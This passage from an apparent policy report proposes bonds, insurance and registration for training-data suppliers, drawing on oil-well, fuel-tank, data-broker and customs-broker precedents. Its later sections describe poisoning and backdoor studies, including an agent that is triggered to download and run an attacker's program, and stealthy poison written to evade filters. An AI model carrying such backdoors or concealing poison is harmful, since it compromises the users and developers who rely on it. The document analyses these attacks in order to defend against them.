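Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in May 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), and a record backlog of more than 11,000 by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). This is consistent with Boomhower, who measured how often departing firms abandoned wells in the years around the change, because orphan wells can continue to accumulate at a lower rate. But the backlog suggests that the bonds were too small or that operators found ways around them.

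Sarah Armitage, an economist at Boston University, discussed both possibilities on a podcast from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. She gave the example of a well that costs $50,000 to plug but carries a bond of only $5,000 to $10,000, so the operator saves money by forfeiting the bond. She also described regulators who hesitate to press a company too hard in case it declares bankruptcy and leaves them with the wells. Texas has since passed a law on plugging long-inactive wells, which the commission must start enforcing in September 2027.

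Operators can also sell their obligations. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states. About 8 per cent change operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tend to go to buyers smaller than the seller. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some of these sales make sense, because small firms can run old wells cheaply, and transferred wells are more likely to keep producing. Others are probably meant to move the plugging cost to a firm that will never pay it. A data supplier could do the same by selling its most doubtful datasets to a company with no assets.

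### Michigan's switch to private insurance

Federal rules issued in 1988 required the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. The usual minimum was $1 million of cover per leak. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, station owners protested, and many states set up funds to pay for clean-ups instead. Most of these funds got their money from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon. Owners typically paid only $100 a year for each tank, regardless of its age or condition.

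By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Indiana's fund had stayed solvent and kept operating. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using state records on about 236,000 tanks. The states have similar climates, which matters because rust causes most serious leaks.

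| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because many stations closed and federal standards were phasing out the worst tanks. Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by 1.53 leaks per hundred sites, or 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 sites, that is some 400 fewer leaks a year, or about 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, the saving is about $400 million.

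These totals assume that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per hundred sites as Illinois's did. But Michigan's rate started higher and had more room to fall. If it had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5. On that assumption, the switch would still have prevented about 2,000 leaks and saved around $245 million.

### How the premiums changed behaviour

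Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's basic yearly premium in 2004 ran from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 per cent. In 1997, a station with three modern fibreglass tanks paid between $825 and $1,350 a year, depending on the insurer. With bare steel tanks from 1975, it would have paid $3,800 to one insurer or $5,610 to another, and a third refused to cover it.

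These differences were big enough to change an owner's decisions. Yin and colleagues consider a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks. Replacing the tanks this year instead of next saves the owner about $3,300 in premiums. Spending the money a year early costs about $2,700, on reasonable assumptions about loans and prices, so replacing them now is worthwhile. Under a state fund, the same owner saves nothing on premiums and has a reason to wait. Choosing a double-walled tank over a basic one adds up to $3,000 to the cost but saves more than $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, after discounting.

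The records fit this explanation. At sites that stayed open throughout, the number of tanks more than twenty years old rose by 31 per cent in Illinois and 15 per cent in Indiana, but did not rise in Michigan. These sites account for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. The rest came from sites that eventually closed. Michigan did not have a larger share of closures than Illinois, but the sites that closed there had been leakier. This may be because old stations that are expensive to insure are more likely to close.

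### What the Michigan comparison leaves open

The study counts reported leaks, so a change in reporting could look like a change in safety. A privately insured owner has some reason not to report a leak, because a claim raises the premium. Yin and his co-authors think underreporting is unlikely to explain much of the result. Failing to report a suspected leak carries a fine of $11,000 a day, inspectors check for leaks when an owner removes a tank, and buyers normally test a site's soil. An insurer can also cancel the cover of an owner who hides a leak. These are good reasons, but they admit that there are no hard data on unreported leaks.

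The earlier figures could also be too high. While the state paid for clean-ups, owners had a strong reason to look for leaks and report them, perhaps even more so once they knew the fund was closing. The study leaves out 1995, which would remove part of any last-minute rush to report. Corp! Magazine's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund Signed Into Law*, by a member of a state advisory board, mentions several documented cases of fraud against the old fund. Nobody has measured how much the extra reporting or the fraud inflated the count.

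Only one state, Michigan, changed its policy, and its tanks were already older than its neighbours'. The study's margins of error account for leaks recorded wrongly, but not for the possibility that Michigan would have diverged from its neighbours anyway. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and the study suggests repeating the analysis there.

Owners in all three states had cover, at a flat price in Illinois and Indiana and at a price based on risk in Michigan. The result is therefore good evidence that pricing matters, but it doesn't show that compulsory insurance makes firms more careful than the threat of being sued does. The Texas study comes closer to testing this effect.

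Michigan set up a new fund at the end of 2014. The advisory board member reported that about 8,500 leaking sites were still waiting for a full clean-up and partly blamed the lack of a fund. Private insurance may have prevented new leaks without dealing with old ones. Under the new scheme, described in the Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015), an owner pays the first $50,000 of each clean-up claim. An owner with fewer than eight tanks can reduce that to $15,000 by paying $500 a year per tank. The fee is the same for old and new tanks, but the owner has more to lose from a leak than under the old fund, which had a $10,000 deductible.

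### Small firms and market concentration

The bond drove many small operators out of business in Texas, but Michigan, which required insurance, lost no more petrol stations overall than Illinois did. Cost probably explains much of the difference. Insurance added $1,000 to $3,000 a year to the costs of a typical Michigan station, in which the owner had invested at least $100,000 to $200,000. For a Texas operator earning less than $27,000 a year, even a small extra cost could take most of the profit.

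Losing small firms has a downside, but some of their exits are part of the benefit of requiring bonds. Suppose that a large firm can run an oil lease for $95,000 a year and causes an average of $10,000 of damage, which it pays for. A small firm can run the lease for $90,000 but causes $30,000 of damage, and it pays only $5,000 of that because it would go bankrupt after a serious accident. The small firm can offer more for the lease because its own costs are $95,000, compared with the large firm's $105,000. But when all the damage is counted, the small firm's operation costs society $120,000. If a bond makes the small firm bear the whole risk, the large firm gets the lease and society saves $15,000 a year. These figures are invented, but the pattern matches what Boomhower found. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost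 production stopped, and it may have been doing more harm than good.

The benefit disappears if small firms pay more for reasons unrelated to risk. In the podcast, Armitage distinguishes two reasons a surety might charge a small operator more. If the operator is more likely to go bankrupt, the higher price is appropriate. If the surety knows little about small companies and can't easily find out more, the bond may shut out good ones. She considers it an open question which reason matters more for oil wells. The second is a serious concern for data suppliers, because sureties know almost nothing about any of them. A careful three-person firm that records a rare language might pay as much as a careless one.

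Concentration could also make poisoned data more dangerous. If a bond pushed most of the trade towards a few large data suppliers, a single poisoned file could reach many more developers, whereas one firm's leaking oil well does not make its competitors' wells leak. The remaining suppliers would have to be much more careful to offset that added risk. Years of violation records showed that larger operators in Texas were safer, but no comparable record exists for data suppliers.

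### Whether a dataset sale meets the same conditions

One condition is that **people can see the harm**. Tests can detect fuel in the soil, and American tank systems have had to include leak detection since 1993. An unplugged well is visible even when the pollution from it is not. A backdoor is much harder to find, so a dataset sale mostly fails this condition. A bonded duty to check comes closer because an inspector can ask for the records.

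**The owner must be known.** Wells and tanks stay where they are, and the state knows who runs them. Boomhower could match every orphan well in the Texas database to an operator. But only half of the blowout records had a usable permit number, so he had to study blowouts across the whole state instead of firm by firm. A dataset licensed under contract from a named supplier meets the condition when it is sold. It may stop meeting it once the developer mixes the files with others, unless someone records where each file came from. Pages collected from the open web rarely meet it.

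**Risk factors that an insurer can observe.** A tank's age, material and number of walls are easy to check, and engineers know how they relate to leaks. An insurer could also check who may upload files to a supplier's collection and whether the supplier signs its files digitally. But it has no history of losses from which to estimate how much restricting uploads or signing files reduces the chance of poisoning. A dataset sale therefore meets this condition only in part, though insurers may still try to price the risk.

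**The duty needs a regulator that enforces it.** Texas could refuse to renew the licence of a firm without a bond, and Michigan inspected 30 to 40 per cent of its tanks each year. These powers don't guarantee enforcement. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that state funds did not always withhold money from owners who broke the technical rules, because they wanted the sites cleaned up. Data suppliers need no such licence and face no routine inspections for poisoned data. A government could impose both on suppliers within its reach, but would have more trouble with a foreign firm that sells files over the internet.

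Texas operators knew how to plug a well, and Michigan's station owners could buy a tank with a thirty-year warranty against rust. Financial pressure gave them a reason to use these well-understood remedies. A data supplier can keep better records and control who edits its files, which should stop some attacks, but no check can guarantee that a large dataset contains no poison. A bond can make a supplier use the checks that exist, but it won't prevent the harm those checks miss.

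## Deciding which suppliers must register

Texas could refuse to renew an oil operator's licence if the operator had no bond, because every operator already needed a licence. Nobody keeps a list of the firms that supply training data, so a legislature that wants bonds or insurance must first decide which suppliers have to register. If the definition is too narrow, careless suppliers can keep trading without registering, but if it is too broad, it will cover volunteers and universities that cannot afford a bond and may stop publishing data.

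### Defining the duty by firm, sale, volume or use

A law could list the trades that must register, such as data brokers, labelling firms and dataset curators. But one company often does several of these jobs, and it can describe itself as whatever is not on the list. California instead defines a data broker by its conduct, as any business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship, as the law firm Wiley explains in *SB 361*. The 2026 register includes General Motors and T-Mobile, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). A list of trades would probably have missed both companies.

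California's definition still leaves out most suppliers of training data. It excludes firms that sell code or synthetic maths problems, because they sell no personal information, websites that sell their own users' posts, because they have a direct relationship with those users, and free repositories, because they sell nothing. The register lists more than 500 brokers, and more than 30 of them have reported sales to developers of generative AI, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

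Even so, a sale is a convenient test because the contract names both parties and the supplier can recover the cost of registering through the price. A law on training data could keep California's focus on sales but cover every kind of data and count a labelling contract as a sale.

The volume of data a firm supplies is a poor basis for a registration threshold, although it would spare small firms. The 250 documents that compromised every model in the experiment described earlier would fall below almost any such threshold. The number of buyers is a better measure, because it shows how far one bad file could spread, and revenue shows what a firm can afford. An owner might still split a business into several companies to keep each one below the threshold, so the figures for companies with the same owner should be added together. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026)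 found brokers on California's register with nearly identical privacy policies that did not mention one another, which may mean that one business was trading under several names.

Requiring registration only for data sold for training would exempt firms that just sell address lists to advertisers. However, a seller doesn't always know what the buyer will do with a file and may prefer not to ask. The developer does know, so the law could require it to state the purpose in the contract. The duty to register would then apply to any supplier that knew, or could easily have found out, that the data was for training.

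### Europe's register of data intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act requires data intermediaries to notify a national authority before they start work. These intermediaries connect those who hold data with those who want to use it. The Act excludes businesses that gather data, add substantial value to it and license the result themselves. Many brokers that sell training data therefore fall outside the Act, as do free repositories.

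The European Commission expected 100 to 150 intermediaries, but only 27 had registered by late 2025, according to a Commission staff paper that the Council of the EU (2025) published. Several governments were slow to appoint an authority, and six still hadn't notified the Commission of one that November. Firms also disliked the conditions that came with registration. In one consultation, half of the respondents called the requirement to provide the service through a separate legal entity especially burdensome. The low count doesn't show how many firms were avoiding the law, because the market was also small, but it suggests keeping registration simple and having an office ready to receive the forms.

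Registration may soon become voluntary. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would let any intermediary trade without registering, but only registered ones could use an official label and logo. The European Parliament's draft report has its own new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions come next. Registration stays mandatory until the institutions agree on a change.

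A voluntary label would help buyers who want to find careful suppliers. But it would do little about a careless supplier whose customers don't mind the risk because other people would bear most of the harm.

### What happened when data brokers had to register

American states have more experience with registers. In April 2025 two advocacy groups, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), compared the data brokers on different states' lists. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* gives a total of just over 750. EFF reported that 291 brokers registered elsewhere were missing from California's register, 309 from Vermont's, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's.

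These gaps don't prove that anyone broke the law. A broker that handles only Texans' data has no duty to register in California, and some firms may have left the business. But the comparison could not detect brokers that had registered nowhere. A regulator can find those only by checking its register against another record, and for training data the obvious one is developers' lists of their suppliers.

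Registration also did not ensure that brokers met their other duties. California gives residents the right to see the data that a broker holds on them. Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, sent requests for this data to the state's registered brokers, and more than 40 per cent never replied (*Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, 2025). A duty to check data for poison would be much less clear than the duty to answer these requests, about which "there's no gray area", according to Sherman, who wrote the Atlantic Council report on AI supply chains (quoted in CyberScoop, *Hundreds of registered data brokers ignore user requests around personal data*).

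In a follow-up, *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) used invented identities to ask brokers to delete personal data. They could not reach 86 of the 535 registered brokers because the website was down, the form was broken or there were no contact details for such requests. They excluded others for reasons such as duplicate entries or demands for sensitive information. Of the 322 brokers they contacted, 70 per cent never reported the outcome. Some of these may have treated an automatic confirmation page as their answer, and a few may have recognised the identity as fake. Other brokers replied that they had deleted the data, though the person had never existed. Data suppliers might be just as ready to certify checks they had not made.

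Brokers must publish figures on consumer requests each year. Gueorguieva and her co-authors found that only 9 per cent of 522 registered brokers published everything required, and 45 per cent published nothing. California can fine a broker $200 a day for failing to register or for deleting data late, but the researchers found no fine for failing to publish these figures, and they think this partly explains the result. Their explanation is plausible, though publishing the figures also takes more work than registering.

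Researchers could run this audit only because California's register listed the brokers to examine. New York City's law on automated hiring tools has no such list, so outsiders cannot tell which employers it covers. California's register was still flawed. The agency replaced missing figures with zeros, so researchers could not tell a broker that had received no requests from one that had left the box blank. A register of data suppliers would need to record "we found no poisoned files" separately from "we did not look".

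### Fines and fees in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) has become stricter about registration. In August 2026 it announced penalties of $116,490 for LocateSmarter and $52,400 for Cybba, accusing both of failing to register on time, according to WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026). Cybba's penalty equals $200 a day for 262 days. LocateSmarter's case also concerned the firm's demand for partial social security numbers from people who wanted to stop the sale of their data. The following month, CalPrivacy warned in *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) that the daily fine also applies while a register entry is wrong. The agency says it has recently taken more than a dozen actions against unregistered brokers.

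It has also voted to raise the yearly fee from $6,000 to $9,500 from January 2027. A firm that stays off the register for a full year risks a fine of $73,000, nearly eight times the new fee. On those figures alone, a firm that puts its chance of detection below 13 per cent would save money by not registering. Publicity and legal costs make hiding less attractive, but a regulator still has to search for missing firms.

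A fine of this size would do much less to enforce an expensive check. In the earlier example, where inspectors visited one supplier in ten, the penalty had to be just over $400,000 to make a $40,000 check worthwhile. The penalty for skipping checks would therefore have to be much larger than the penalty for failing to register.

The fee could be a burden on a very small firm. But CalPrivacy raised it to pay for an online system that passes residents' deletion requests to every broker. A register of data suppliers would not need that system, so its fee could probably be lower.

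### Customs brokers as a model

Customs brokers must qualify before they may do business, and they must keep checking the people they deal with. They prepare importers' paperwork, including the classification and value of the goods and the duty owed. They work between a government that cannot open every container and clients who may be lying. A dataset broker is in a similar position between a developer and sources the developer has never met.

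Canada requires $50,000 of security before it issues or renews a customs broker's licence, under Justice Canada's *Customs Brokers Licensing Regulations* (current to March 2026). If the broker is a company, at least one officer must normally have scored 60 per cent or more on a professional examination. All directors must be of good character, and most must be Canadian citizens or permanent residents. The licence lasts a year at most. The broker must report any change of ownership immediately and keep its records for six years after the goods arrive. The government can cancel the licence for fraud, insolvency or incompetence, but it must give 30 days' notice and let the broker respond.

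The American rules cover clients in more detail. A 2016 amendment to the broker statute, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Customs brokers*, required regulations on how brokers must verify an importer's identity. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Accuracy of Importer of Record Data Submitted to CBP* (2026) instructs brokers to make sure the address, email and telephone number they submit belong to the importer. Neither a post office box nor the broker's own email address is acceptable. If the details are wrong, the agency voids the importer's number, and the importer cannot bring in goods until the agency restores it.

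The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a broker that discovers a client's error to tell the client promptly, explain how to correct it and keep a record of the advice. A broker that drops a client for deliberately trying to use it for fraud must report the client's name, the date and the reason to the government (CustomsMobile, *False information*). This rule dates from October 2022. In the proposal, customs officials said they wanted brokers to act as "force multipliers" against fraud (quoted in DLA Piper, 2023).

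These duties would translate to a dataset broker roughly as follows:

| Customs broker's duty | Equivalent for a dataset broker |
|---|---|
| Employ an officer who has passed an examination (Canada) | Employ someone with tested knowledge of data security |
| Give $50,000 of security before trading (Canada) | Post a bond before the first sale |
| Keep records for six years after import (Canada) | Keep records of each file's source for as long as buyers are likely to use models trained on it |
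| Confirm that the importer's details are its own (US) | Confirm who is behind each source, and that the source agreed to supply the data |
| Tell a client about errors and how to correct them (US) | Tell the source and every buyer about a suspect file |
| Report a client dropped for attempted fraud (US) | Report a source dropped for attempted poisoning |

The last duty could be the most useful, because a source that one broker rejects can otherwise go to another. But the American version requires a broker to report only after it has concluded that the client intended fraud and has ended the relationship, so a broker that never looks closely has nothing to report. Dataset brokers should have to report earlier, when they find files that appear deliberately altered, whether or not they keep the source.

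Customs brokers have objected to the reporting rule. One told a 2023 conference that it turned brokers into "enforcement officers" and that his colleagues in Laredo, Texas, wanted a better definition of fraud (International Trade Today, *Customs Brokers Need Training on Identifying Fraud, Former CBP Official Says*, 2023). The complaint would be stronger for training data, because an altered file may result from an attack, an accident or ordinary editing. A regulator could partly address this complaint by publishing examples and protecting brokers who report in good faith.

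Customs brokers rarely see the goods. In *Due diligence for customs brokers*, Danks (2025) explains that Australian brokers rely on their clients' documents, yet may be liable for underpaid duty as if they owned the cargo. She advises them to search for a client online, to call a number from a public directory, and to be suspicious of anyone they can reach only by email or mobile phone. A dataset broker could make the same checks cheaply. Unlike a customs broker, it usually has the files, so it can also test a sample, though the test may miss a backdoor.

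It is hard to say how much these duties reduce customs fraud. In the White House's *Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026), a June executive order, the president blamed "loopholes, insufficient enforcement mechanisms, and outdated processes" for continuing evasion and ordered maximum penalties for brokers who fail to carry out due diligence. Evasion might have been worse without the duties, but neither the order nor the later customs notice compares fraud before and after the 2022 rule. Customs brokerage is therefore useful mainly as a source of workable rules. The Texas and Michigan studies are much better evidence of how firms respond to a financial duty.

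### Free repositories and individual contributors

A definition based on sales exempts Common Crawl, Wikipedia and university archives, which is sensible because having to post a bond could force them to shut down. Individual contributors should be exempt too. Few people would correct an encyclopaedia article or upload a set of photographs if they had to register first, and an attacker would give a false name. A labelling firm that pays freelancers can register and keep a record of who did what.

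However, exempting free data might increase the amount of poisoned data in use. Registered suppliers would have to raise their prices to cover bonds and checks, and some developers would switch to free data that nobody had checked. To avoid this, a developer that downloads free data could take on the duties that a seller would have had. It would record where the files came from, make the required checks and bear the consequences of skipping them. Developers would then have less to gain by switching to free data.

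Some free repositories have rich owners, such as Amazon, that could easily afford to register. But a host may know little about what its users upload, and a duty to vet every file might lead it to stop hosting them. Regulators could reasonably require a large commercial host to record who uploaded each dataset and to warn users when it removes one. Smaller repositories could register voluntarily, as the EU now proposes for data intermediaries. They would have a reason to register if developers could skip checks that a registered repository had already made.

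### Foreign sellers

A regulator can do little to a foreign seller with no local assets. Customs law already deals with this problem. The law firm Kelley Drye (2026) explains that a foreign company may import goods into the United States if it has a resident agent who can accept legal papers. The company must also post a customs bond. The June 2026 order goes further by directing officials to restrict foreign importers' use of continuous bonds, which cover many shipments, and to make these importers either join a government security programme or use a broker that belongs to it. The stated reason is that foreign importers can refuse to pay what they owe when their assets and staff are overseas.

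The customs agency has also told brokers in the programme to expect a duty to vet foreign clients more closely. According to Shapiro's *Executive Order 14411 and Strengthening Customs Enforcement*, brokers will have to check a client's ownership, American assets, compliance history and ability to pay.

A foreign data supplier could likewise register through a local agent and post its bond with a local institution. It might try to avoid this by setting up a shell company in the buyer's country. To prevent the same evasion by importers, the order treats them as located in the United States only if they have their main place of business, significant activity and sufficient tangible assets there. A data law could use this test, but many honest data firms have few tangible assets. It would be simpler to require the same bond from every supplier and a local agent only from those abroad.

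A rule on foreign sellers is harder to enforce because customs officers can't hold data at the border until someone posts a bond, as they can with a shipping container. The government can intervene only when a developer buys the data, so the rule will work only if developers have a duty not to buy from unregistered sellers.

### Putting part of the duty on developers

California and the EU already require developers to disclose some information about their training data. California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets covering 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The categories include the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty on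 developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

xAI has challenged AB 2013 as unconstitutional. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). In July the Knight Institute, which studies free speech, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

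Neither law requires anyone to check data for poison, and a summary for the public may be too general to identify a small supplier. But developers could give a regulator a full list of their suppliers in confidence, and the regulator could compare it with the register to see which suppliers had not registered. This would reveal less to competitors than publication does, so developers would have less reason to challenge it in court.

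Developers are much easier to regulate than suppliers. There are fewer of them, most have more money, and each knows, or could record, what it trained on. A law could put the whole duty on developers and leave private contracts to govern suppliers. But developers that bought the same dataset would each have to repeat checks that the supplier could make once, and none could trace the data as far back as the supplier could.

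A combined rule seems better. Anyone whose sales of training data exceed a modest threshold would have to register, and a developer could use data in a commercial model only if it came from a registered supplier or the developer took on the supplier's obligations itself. Customs law is similar, in that every shipment has an "importer of record" who is liable for the import duty, whoever made the goods. The developer would take on the supplier's obligations for free data and for data bought from sellers below the threshold.

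This rule would be hardest on small developers, because a start-up that trains on hundreds of free datasets could not investigate all of them. The law could exempt research models and models with few users, but if a research model became popular, its developer would have to check the data late, perhaps after the original web pages had changed. The duty should also apply when a developer offers a model to the public in the country, wherever it trained the model. Otherwise a developer could avoid the register by training abroad.

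## Writing the provenance and poisoning checks a supplier must make

Registered suppliers and their inspectors need to know what the supplier's duty requires. A provenance check examines where data came from, who has handled it and whether it has changed since. Other checks search the data itself for poison. Provenance checks are inexpensive and dependable but stop only some attacks. Searching for poison could in principle stop the rest, but current methods miss a great deal.

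### Checking whether data has changed

The joint guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends several provenance checks. The simplest uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one letter or pixel changes the code, and with a good hash function there is no known practical way to make an altered file with the original code.

Hashes defeat the attack described earlier, in which an attacker could poison COYO-700M by spending $60 on expired domains. Suppose a curator downloads a photograph of a road sign in 2022, calculates its hash and publishes the hash beside the photograph's web address. In 2024 the domain expires, and an attacker buys it and puts a doctored photograph at the same address. A developer that downloads the doctored version in 2026 gets a different hash and discards the file. But if the attacker already owned the site in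 2022 and had put the doctored photograph there, the curator would have hashed that version. The developer's check would then pass, because the file hasn't changed since the curator listed it.

Hash checks also remove some good data. Website owners resize and compress pictures for innocent reasons, and each change produces a new hash.

An attacker who breaks into the site that hosts a dataset may be able to replace the published checksums as well as the files. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording the history of digital files, describes this weakness in a common format for listing software components. The format includes a checksum for each file but no signature, so an attacker can edit the checksum.

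A digital signature prevents this. The curator signs the dataset's hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The agencies recommend signing the original dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. An outsider then can't pass off an altered copy as the curator's. An employee with a valid key still can, but the signature shows whose key was used.

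An append-only log records every change to a dataset, and nobody can alter or delete an earlier entry without leaving a trace. A supplier might log the arrival of files, the removal of duplicates and the cropping of pictures, with a signed hash at each step. If someone adds files between two steps, the hashes no longer match. The log also makes it hard for a supplier to fabricate the dataset's history after a buyer complains. The agencies advise developers to verify the database's certificate before each training run and to abort the run if the check fails. They accept that suppliers sometimes have to delete old material, and the log could then keep the deleted file's hash.

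Content credentials put this information into a standard form that can stay with the data as it passes between firms. Each credential is a signed record of a file's hash, its origin and any edits. A picture or video can hold the record inside the file, but a text dataset needs a separate "sidecar" file. For a large collection, C2PA suggests one top-level credential that lists the address and hash of every file. This credential can also record how a developer divides the data between training and testing, which an attacker could also tamper with. A credential shows who vouches for a file, but the file may still be harmful.

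The agencies also want curators to download the content at the listed addresses again periodically, and to remove or flag any address whose content has changed. This can catch a newly bought domain even if some developers never check hashes. But an attacker can act between two visits, or have the website send a clean picture to the curator and a doctored one to everyone else.

The agencies suggest countering the well-timed Wikipedia edits described earlier by copying the pages in random order, or by freezing edits until volunteers have had time to review them. But these measures protect only a small part of the data. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in a modern dataset for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

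Pages crawled from the web have no approved original to compare them with. The agencies suggest that a developer could trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. But the developer would lose most rare material, and an attacker who can post on thousands of sites at once might still pass the test.

### How little poison an attacker needs

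Data that was bad from the start may contain very little poison, and someone has to find it. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models got more data, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack counted as successful if the finished model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

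The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer trains a model on examples of good answers. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

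A model that writes gibberish does fairly little harm. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a much more dangerous backdoor would survive later training. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. A file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic was meant to trigger the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts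 on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. It performed as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tasks, so a standard test of ability would not have exposed the backdoor.

In a single training run with a different trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents lowered the success rate from 20 to 1.4 per cent, so 250 documents may be too few for a reliable backdoor of this kind. But success rose steadily with model size, and commercial models are far larger than those tested, so it would be unwise to rely on 250 being too few.

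### Inspecting a sample

An inspector who cannot read a whole dataset might read a random sample. Suppose 250 documents are poisoned and the inspector reads a fraction f of the dataset. The chance of missing any one poisoned document is 1 − f, so the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f)²⁵⁰. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in the sample, the chance of missing all of them must be 0.05, which makes f about 1.2 per cent. The inspector would have to read about 12,000 documents out of one million, or 1.2 million out of 100 million.

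A rule should therefore set the sample size as a share of the dataset. If it required 1,000 documents from every dataset, the inspector would have a 22 per cent chance of drawing a poisoned document from a dataset of one million, but only a 0.25 per cent chance from one of 100 million.

Reading 12,000 documents at two minutes each takes 400 hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to $40,000, the cost of the yearly check in the earlier example. Reading 1.2 million documents would cost $4 million, ten times what that check was worth to society, so only software could check that many at a reasonable price.

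The inspector also has to recognise the poison. If the chance of recognising a poisoned document is r, the chance of missing everything becomes (1 − f × r)²⁵⁰, and the sample must be larger:

| Chance of recognising a poisoned document | Share of the dataset to inspect | Out of 1 million | Out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 2.4% | 24,000 | 2.4 million |
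| 10% | 12% | 120,000 | 12 million |
| 2% | 60% | 600,000 | 60 million |

At 1 per cent, even reading every document gives only a 92 per cent chance of finding one.

Almost anyone would notice the documents that Souly and colleagues used, because they break off into random text. The ones that Hu and colleagues wrote are much harder to spot. One reads like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentions the malicious command as an installation step. Poison in ordinary prose had a success rate of 92.7 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for imitation conversations that showed an agent obeying the trigger.

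A supplier that finds one poisoned document must still remove enough of the others to stop the attack. If 100 documents are too few to create a backdoor, a filter has to remove 60 per cent of an attack that uses 250. An attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500, which raises the required share to 96 per cent, or 10,000, which raises it to 99 per cent. However, a bigger attack is easier to catch by sampling. If 10,000 documents out of 100 million are poisoned, an inspector needs to read only about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of drawing one. Using a filter and a sample together therefore makes it harder for the attacker to choose a number large enough to survive the filter but small enough to escape the sample.

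### How well filters find poisoned files

Filters can catch crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters that a supplier could run. One flags examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a normal dataset. The other asks an AI model, GPT-5.1-mini, to pick out suspicious examples. Both caught every poisoned example in a published attack that inserts a made-up word. On a clean dataset, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of the examples and the AI judge 7.8 per cent.

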